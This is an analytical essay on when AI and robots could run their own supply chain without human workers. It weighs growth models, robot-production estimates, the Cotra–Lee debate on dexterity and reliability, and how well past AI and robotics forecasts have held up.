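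Robot costs also matter more than the essay suggests. In the technical version, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 years at present working hours, whereas according to the essay it would not slow growth significantly.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a half-finished factory ties up materials that could have been multiplying elsewhere. For an economy with one good and a delay of τ years, the growth rate satisfies

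g = α × e^(−gτ)

where α is the growth rate without the delay. In the example above, a one-year delay lowers g from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises the doubling time from 14 months to 21. Doubling α would then bring it down only to 13 months, because better machines don't shorten the wait. Binder still gets a doubling time well under two years, partly because he thinks robot crews could put up a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

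Growth could also be faster than the table shows, because today's production methods suit a world where labour is expensive. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if the economy did without offices and drivers' cabs, used cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returned to some older methods. For example, a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Binder is unsure how much several of these changes would add.

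An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had made his own, cruder estimate that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year, or in five weeks if it ran day and night, used shorter-lived equipment and made everything a fifth of the size.

None of these rates would apply at first, because today's economy makes few robots and has few of the machine tools needed to make more, though it makes plenty of consumer goods. From this starting point, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

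### From 16,000 humanoids to millions

In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many robots people could build without much help from robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach about 16 million in 2030. But after examining factories and components, they consider only 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, even if demand surges at the end of 2027.

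The two figures are further apart than they look, because if production doubled every six months and totaled 16 million in 2030, it would be running at about 30 million a year by that December. However, 1.5 to 3 million is a cautious estimate. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million is plausible, but they think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

One reason to doubt the trend is that it started from a tiny base. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, so past sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that can. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, which have been useful in factories for decades, in 2025. At the recent growth rate, annual production would take eight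 years to double.

The scarcest components are reducers, the gears that connect a motor to a joint. They lower the motor's speed and increase its force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type that bears heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into humanoids. The supply of another type, common in elbows, sets the same limit.

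Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to at least quadruple by 2030, which would support roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could increase production 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. But each robot could need at least three times as many reducers if most manufacturers adopted hands like those on the current version of Tesla's Optimus robot, which have roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) each.

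The need to build factories would delay growth more than permanently limit it. If money is not a constraint, building a new factory takes six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030, enough for only four six-month doublings.

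The factories themselves would not be an extraordinary project. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

### Lessons from wartime production

Wars show how quickly manufacturers can respond when governments will pay almost anything. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in production before and after several such shocks. The last column shows the growth rate after each shock divided by the rate before it.

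| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 (no growth) | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
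| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 (no growth) | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière treat speedups of 1.4 to 2.2 times as the range for the most comparable cases. For humanoids, they suppose that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches 200,000 a year. At that rate, production grows 2.5 times a year. Multiplying this growth by 1.4 gives 3.5 times a year, which brings production to about 9 million humanoids a year after three years. Multiplying it by 2.2 brings production to about 34 million. They give the range as 10 to 30 million, which is higher than their estimate from factories and components.

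Wartime cases may be either too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to how fast robot production could grow. Governments at war can order whole industries to switch products, which companies can't do. But robots that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any weapon has.

Todd makes a bolder comparison with car factories, which switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and car factories were half as efficient at making robots, they could make roughly a billion robots a year, and might reach that rate in under five years.

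A commenter on Todd's article replied that factories more often stop for lack of parts and that precise joints are much harder to make than cars, and expected the increase to take 20 years. Car factories handle enough material for a billion robots, but the world makes enough planetary reducers for only half a million, which supports the objection at least for the early years. Todd acknowledged that some component might become the bottleneck. He calculated that without the car factories, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion.

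### What the estimates take for granted

All of these estimates assume robots that can do most physical work, which nobody has built yet. Epoch AI separately reviewed robot manipulation and found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and that most demonstrations involve a robot trained for one task in one setting.

Slowness alone would not stop the loop. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At a tenth of the speed, it would take a little over a year. An economy with such slow robots would need ten times as many, which is similar to Binder's case where robots cost ten times as much, and it would still double in about two years. A robot that can't do a necessary task is a bigger problem. Binder replies that people could do the remaining tasks for a while. The loop would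 then still depend on them.

Binder also argues that hardware doesn't hold robots back. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery. This shows that machines can do skilled work when a competent mind controls them. But people put up with the drawbacks of remote control in these cases because nobody could be there in person, so the examples are little evidence that machines could do ordinary jobs quickly and reliably. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Agility, which makes humanoid robots, has achieved the reliability that factories demand in some specific uses, but not in a general-purpose robot.

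Input-output tables measure purchases in dollars and average over whole industries, so they can hide a shortage of an inexpensive but crucial part. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this concern about advanced chips, which take a long time to bring into production. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital needed, and that extra spending could make up for long lead times. He also said he hadn't studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

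Binder accounts for wear: in his tables, equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2% to 4%. He assumes that machines age at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear instead rises with use, his growth rate for round-the-clock operation falls by only about 2.5 percentage points. Wear also matters less when growth is fast. If robots last three years and production doubles every year, the robots wearing out now were built when production was an eighth as large, so replacing them takes an eighth of current output.

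Raw materials are a weaker objection, since mining makes up only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to around a year and a half. However, his solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little.

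Regulation could slow the loop considerably. Humanoids in factories must already meet the safety rules for industrial machines, and engineers are still writing a separate standard for robots that balance on legs. Asterisk notes that driverless taxis will take years to spread even though the technology basically works. Binder accepts that rules will delay deployment but doubts that they could prevent it, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, says in its summary that output would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation". But some of his fastest estimates assume that AI removes regulatory delays altogether.

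Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder leaves the starting date open, writing that nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If self-sufficient AI needs tens of millions of robots, and making them takes three to five years once the technology works, Cotra's date of early 2036 requires capable robots by about 2031 to 2033.

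## Why do informed forecasters differ by decades on the same event?

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee accept the same definition of self-sufficient AI, so the question's wording can't explain the gap between their forecasts. In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

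They disagree much less about AI software. Lee had said before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects machinery to cause the delay. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a robot with human physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable copies. Subtracting that from his median of fifty years leaves roughly 30 to 40 years before anyone has the prototype. Even if mass production took only three to five years, his median would come forward by just 5 to 17 years. So most of the gap between the two forecasts, which is at least forty years, comes from how long each expects the prototype to take.

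### Bad brains or bad bodies?

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful, and factories are already producing thousands of them. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also fall well short, especially in balance and handling objects.

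Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues in detail that hands are a problem for humanoid robots. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. Researchers have built many robot hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says that none is strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most factory robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups.

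Brooks also thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models were trained on signals that people already knew how to record and transmit. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoids, plan to train them on video of people at work, but video doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing. Brooks concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Cotra thinks robots will more likely than not be able to run mines and chip factories by early 2036.

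One reader suggested that other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch, much as self-driving cars add laser ranging to their cameras. Brooks replied that he was criticizing only the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. He also admits that language models, which had no experience of the physical world, astonished him and most other researchers. Learning from video might surprise him too, although another reader pointed out that no collection of data on skilled handwork matches the text on the internet.

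The match experiment also gives Cotra's view some support, because the woman did light the match. Robots that took four times as long as people could still run an industrial economy if there were enough of them. But she had learned to handle matches with normal fingertips, and she could still feel the rest of her hand. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a robot could learn such tasks without touch.

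Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. He expects capable AI to make similarly good use of simple grippers, especially if engineers design tools that attach directly to a robot arm. Brooks told readers who raised disability that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work, whereas the makers of humanoids promise that no restructuring will be needed. But self-sufficient AI doesn't depend on that promise, because it could use factories designed for clumsy robots. Lee accepts this, and suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the machines they operated had bigger knobs.

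### Robots that keep breaking down

Lee considers reliability as serious a problem as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor failed won't pay for itself.

A self-sufficient population of machines wouldn't need to make a profit, but it would have to do its own repairs. The share of robot labour that repairs take up is

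robot work per repair / working time between breakdowns

Suppose a robot breaks down after every seven days of work. If each repair takes one robot-day, including the work of making spare parts, repairs use up a seventh of all robot labour. If each repair takes seven robot-days, repairs use up all of it, and no robots are left to mine quartz or make chips. Adding more robots wouldn't help, because the new ones would break down just as often.

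Brooks doubts that robots can get cheaper the way chips did, because a machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. A $100,000 humanoid would then cost $25,000, less than the $30,000 price at which Binder calculated a robot could pay for itself in six weeks. So even the price limit Brooks describes would not stop robots from spreading, provided they could do a person's work and keep doing it.

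### Has the production curve started?

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were as good as human bodies and production was doubling every year. Lee largely agreed that he would, saying that output and cost become very predictable once manufacturing starts to scale up. But he doesn't think today's humanoids are the start of that growth, because they can't yet do the work.

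He also thinks that reliability is much harder to forecast than production. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very difficult. That improvement requires a hundredfold reduction in errors, or 6.6 halvings. It would take less than seven years if errors halved every year, but more than sixteen if they halved every two and a half years. The number of robots that factories make can't be used to determine which rate is right.

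### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI to do this work, because automating it is profitable. She also expected AI to become much better at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments. Lee questioned the profit, since replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries but might not make the factory run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build factories in new places. Cotra added that the Taiwanese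 manufacturer TSMC already struggled to meet AI companies' demand for chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the knowledge hardest to teach new staff would also be hard to teach AI.

In Lee's thought experiment, the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them, whereas Cotra's forecast gives AI up to ten years to learn alongside them. Even that might not be enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI may have to learn tacit knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, partly because companies don't want to share sensitive data. Mistakes made while learning would also cost far more in a chip factory than in a chatbot.

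Collier also asked about the thousands of obscure components that chip-making depends on, since companies have less incentive to automate making them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad, and she thinks robots will learn physical work in a similar way.

Forecasts of when AI's supply chain could run without people depend heavily on whether suppliers would automate independently or together. Suppose that AI relies on 100 kinds of supplier and each has a 95% chance of being able to run without people by a certain date. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 can do so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If a single general-purpose robot would make all of them ready together, the chance is 95%.

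### A route without robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without using large numbers of robots. It could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, if it were far more capable than any person. In her original essay, she imagines bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Although bacteria show that such machines can exist, it doesn't follow that anyone could design them soon.

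Lee thinks that sufficiently capable AI would probably find a solution, but that the solution might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which surpass birds in some respects but are less energy-efficient and can't land on a branch. Similarly, machines made of steel and plastic might never match the human hand, which heals when cut.

Cotra gives no separate probability for this route, but says it is hard to justify a very low one. If the two routes were independent, someone who gave this one a 20% chance within ten years would need only a 37.5% chance of success with robots, rather than 50%, to reach 50% overall.

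More capable AI might also speed up work on robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI 2027, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière estimated that converting one American car plant takes six to ten months. Kokotajlo's timing therefore requires either a much faster conversion or a robot design that needs almost no correction.

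### The last tasks left to people

Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. For example, a robot bolted to a factory floor might do the assembly while a person brings it boxes of parts. The remaining tasks would be scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. If AI depends on a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do the 1% the robots can't. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

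Binder is much less worried about the remaining tasks. He argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks can do the twentieth.

This calculation assumes that every freed worker can take on the remaining work. Let h be the share of work that only people can do, and m the share of freed workers who are able to move to where it is and learn to do it. If every product needs the same mix of tasks as before, production can grow by a factor of

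1 + m × (1 − h) / h

before it runs out of people.

| Freed workers who can switch | Growth if people do 5% of the work | Growth if people do 1% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times | 100 times |
| Half | 10.5 times | 50.5 times |
| One in ten | 2.9 times | 10.9 times |
| None | no growth | no growth |

Suppose AI automates 95% of work, people must still do the other 5%, and the labor needed for that 5% grows in proportion to output. If output doubles every year and every freed worker can switch to the remaining work, there are enough people until output has grown twentyfold, which takes a little over four years. If only one freed worker in ten can switch, people run short after about a year and a half.

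Workers may be easier to retrain than to relocate. Lee agrees with Cotra that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces, and he thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. But people would still have to get to the site, which might be a mine in Chile. Small sites also waste labour. If robots take over 99% of the work at a mine with 20 workers, the rest would fill only a fifth of one person's time. The mine still needs that person on site, so it saves 19 workers and its output per worker rises 20-fold instead of 100-fold.

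Binder is forecasting growth, which can continue while people do some of the work, whereas self-sufficient AI can't depend on even one person. The economy could therefore grow twentyfold, as Binder expects, while self-sufficient AI is still decades away, as Lee expects. Binder thinks somebody will probably have automated the last human tasks by then. A much larger economy would have more money and more AI to devote to those tasks, but they would be the ones that had proved hardest to automate.

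### What happened to delivery robots and self-driving cars?

Lee's forecast relies heavily on his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects a combination of low profit margins, maintenance work and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable.

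According to Narayanan and Kapoor, developing self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradually testing them in harder conditions, collecting data and improving the software. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also attributes much of the delay to the need for field trials before each new generation of software.

Once the cars worked, their use grew quickly. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Rides doubled about every six and a half months, slightly faster than METR's original trend for time horizons.

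Growth in California has since been slower. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Ridership fell over the summer, probably because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. Growth may be faster in newer markets. In October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five urban areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

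Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times as many as Waymo would complete in a year at its March rate. Waymo's rides would have to double nine times to match that, which would take five years at the pace of 2024 to 2026, or 15 years at the recent Californian pace. The history of self-driving cars therefore supports Lee's expectation of a long wait for a reliable machine more clearly than his expectation of a slow increase afterwards.

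Waymo's cars also still need people. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped cars in California about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. Remote help can solve many problems, which weakens Lee's claim that somebody has to be on site. But the police or fire service have occasionally had to deal with stranded cars in San Francisco.

Driving may be a poor comparison for factory work. Developers of self-driving cars had to expand their trials cautiously because a mistake can kill a stranger, whereas a robot in a fenced-off area can drop a box and try again. The robot does have far more kinds of task to learn than a car, however. Starship's delivery robots are slow and fairly harmless, but they still spread more slowly than Lee expected. Collier suggested that profit explains the difference, since automating a chip factory would be worth far more than delivering lunches.

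### Could the AI industry automate itself first?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast self-sufficient AI, but they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. They point to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much more once their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

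Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Better product design can therefore remove some delays quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the most stubborn ones come from regulation and institutions. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

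Cotra expects much shorter delays within the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is keen on new technology and mostly doesn't sell to consumers, and AI companies are already automating their own research. If a supplier is slow to automate, she argues, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself. Binder similarly thinks that in the wider economy, AI that could do any job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains.

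Cotra's reply is convincing for AI research, where agents already do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is weaker for mines and power stations, because an AI company that bought one would have to follow the same safety and environmental rules as the previous owner. Self-sufficiency requires every essential supplier to operate without people, so the date depends on the slowest supplier to automate.

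### What would change their minds?

The disagreements fall into four kinds.

| Kind of disagreement | Reason for an earlier date | Reason for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Robots may gain many skills together, as language models did | Robots may take as long as self-driving cars |
| Bottleneck | The main obstacle is control software, which is improving | Hands, repairs, tacit knowledge and the last tasks are also obstacles |
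| Feedback | Far more capable AI could speed up robotics or find another route | A new kind of technology could still take decades |
| Diffusion | AI companies and their suppliers will automate themselves first | Each industry has to adapt separately |

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robot control stagnated, or if automation didn't spread further through the production of chips and power. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be cost, which might fall along an experience curve. Brooks's objection is much stronger if nobody knows how to build such a hand.

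Lee would move his date earlier if humanoids improved faster than he expects in price, capability and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would also change his mind, even if they weren't very good. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to keep improving its own design, but a single impressive or disappointing model wouldn't change their view.

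Some evidence could make both Cotra and Lee more confident in their own views. If specialised robots spread rapidly through factories but few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would see the automation she expects, while Lee would see a sign that people were still essential for the remaining work.

Cotra proposes measuring how many people AI depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If the number were 10 million and fell at a steady percentage rate, it would have to halve about every nine months to reach 1,000 in ten years, or about every 45 months to reach 1,000 in fifty years. Lee also expects robots to take over up to 99% of many jobs, so even a hundredfold fall, to 100,000 people, might not settle the argument. He and Cotra disagree most about whether the number could then fall to zero.

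## Whose forecasts about AI have been closest so far?

Cotra and Lee won't know for years which of them is right about self-sufficient AI, but many narrower forecasts can already be checked. On AI benchmarks, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, and AI specialists were less wrong than people chosen for their general forecasting skill. AI 2027, the best-known fast scenario, mostly overestimated progress. On humanoid robots, Rodney Brooks's sceptical forecasts have been much more accurate than Tesla's promises.

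### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have come due.

Three of them were about how well AI models would do on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

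| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all the questions resolved so far, which also covered weapons and energy, superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate.

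Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and worse than one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. These results support extrapolating AI trends less than they seem to, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

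The institute's expert panel, which later put AGI at 2050, also underestimated AI on a harder benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

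This apparent miss of several years was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 comes to about two problems, so the three additional problems GPT-5.2 solved were equivalent to four years of expected progress.

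In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report for any model by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Doubling every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated, would have given about 3.4 hours, and doubling every four months about 6.4. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a score of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

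The panel's forecasts were probably too low. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. METR's November update put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. The 50% horizon was nearly eleven times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 and at least five times for Mythos Preview. If similar ratios hold for the best models now, their 80% horizon is between four and eight hours.

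### How close was AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and later graded its own predictions for that year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months.

The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about compute, which mostly grew roughly as predicted, so a plain average of all fifteen gives 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project was grading its own predictions, which invites leniency, but it preferred to average by category, which gives a lower figure of 58% to 66%.

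The individual results vary widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching that value in June.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025.

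*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, judged the first of these predictions more favorably. It credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting a model try each problem several times and submitting its best attempt. Two graders can therefore disagree about whether a prediction failed, even when a computer marks the test.

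The authors' materials contain two forecasts of time horizons. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model. The curve on their published graph, which contained an error, was too fast, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times its pace.

Keeping pace with the model in 2025 was also a weak test, because its trajectory becomes far steeper later. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If the best models are now at four to eight hours, they are four or five doublings short of that. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, closing the gap would take at least 14 months.

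The AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, though these are easier to meet. One was that companies write down rules for a model's behaviour and train the model to follow them, which the group admits was already true when it published the scenario. But the group had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and it now puts the lead at two months or less.

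### Why a forecaster's date can move without being wrong

During 2025, Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates later. In April, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work was 2031. In July, after the team corrected its model, it was 2033. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected coding to be fully automated in 2029, and Lifland expected this in the early 2030s.

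Newspapers reported this as a retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the coverage, including an article in The Guardian, contained substantial errors. Part of the confusion comes from the scenario. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team chose that year for its story, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was always later.

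AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast dates for an "automated coder" earlier. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR scored new models, both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.

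Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. So perhaps a third of his revision came from his judgement about what an automated coder needs, and most of the rest from the measured trend. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again, with somewhat more confidence.

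Forecasts on Metaculus have moved much further. Around 2020, its users expected the "first general AI system" to be several decades away. By July 2026, their forecast was October 2032, about six years away.

A change in a forecaster's median date doesn't show that the earlier date was a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 13% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it still hasn't happened after five years is 0.87^5, or about 50%, so the median date is always about five years away. Each year without the event moves that date one year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the event's causes.

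Forecasters also change their median dates in response to new evidence, as they should. Someone who expects automated coders in 2028 if the trend holds and in 2034 if it breaks will name a year in between, and will have to abandon it once it is clear whether the trend has held.

A revision that others could have predicted is a better sign of error. If everyone can see that a forecaster's next date will be earlier, the forecaster should have moved it already. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates in both directions, which is roughly what good forecasters should do. The long shift toward earlier dates on Metaculus looks more like a crowd reacting too slowly. But a few large surprises, such as ChatGPT, could also have caused it, and the users answering in 2026 aren't the same people who answered in 2020.

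### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has graded them himself every year since. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, and in a few that it would not happen before 2050. In January 2026 Brooks judged that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

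Brooks had predicted, for example, that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. Large language models fit both parts of the prediction. He gives himself credit for the timing but says he had no idea what the big thing would be.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settles seven more predictions ahead of their dates. He counts the six "no earlier than" predictions as correct. Two of these are about robots: one that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that carries a parcel from a van into a house. He had put both no earlier than 2028, and nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated either. He was wrong about the seventh, that tourist flights to the edge of space would be running more than once a week by 2026.

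A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Brooks's forecast about the robot for elderly people would be equally correct if the robot arrived in 2028, in 2060 or never. His record is therefore good evidence that robotics has moved more slowly than its promoters claimed, but it does little to show that he can name the right year. Brooks more or less concedes this about Mars. He now thinks his dates for people living there were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them "not wrong" because of how he worded them.

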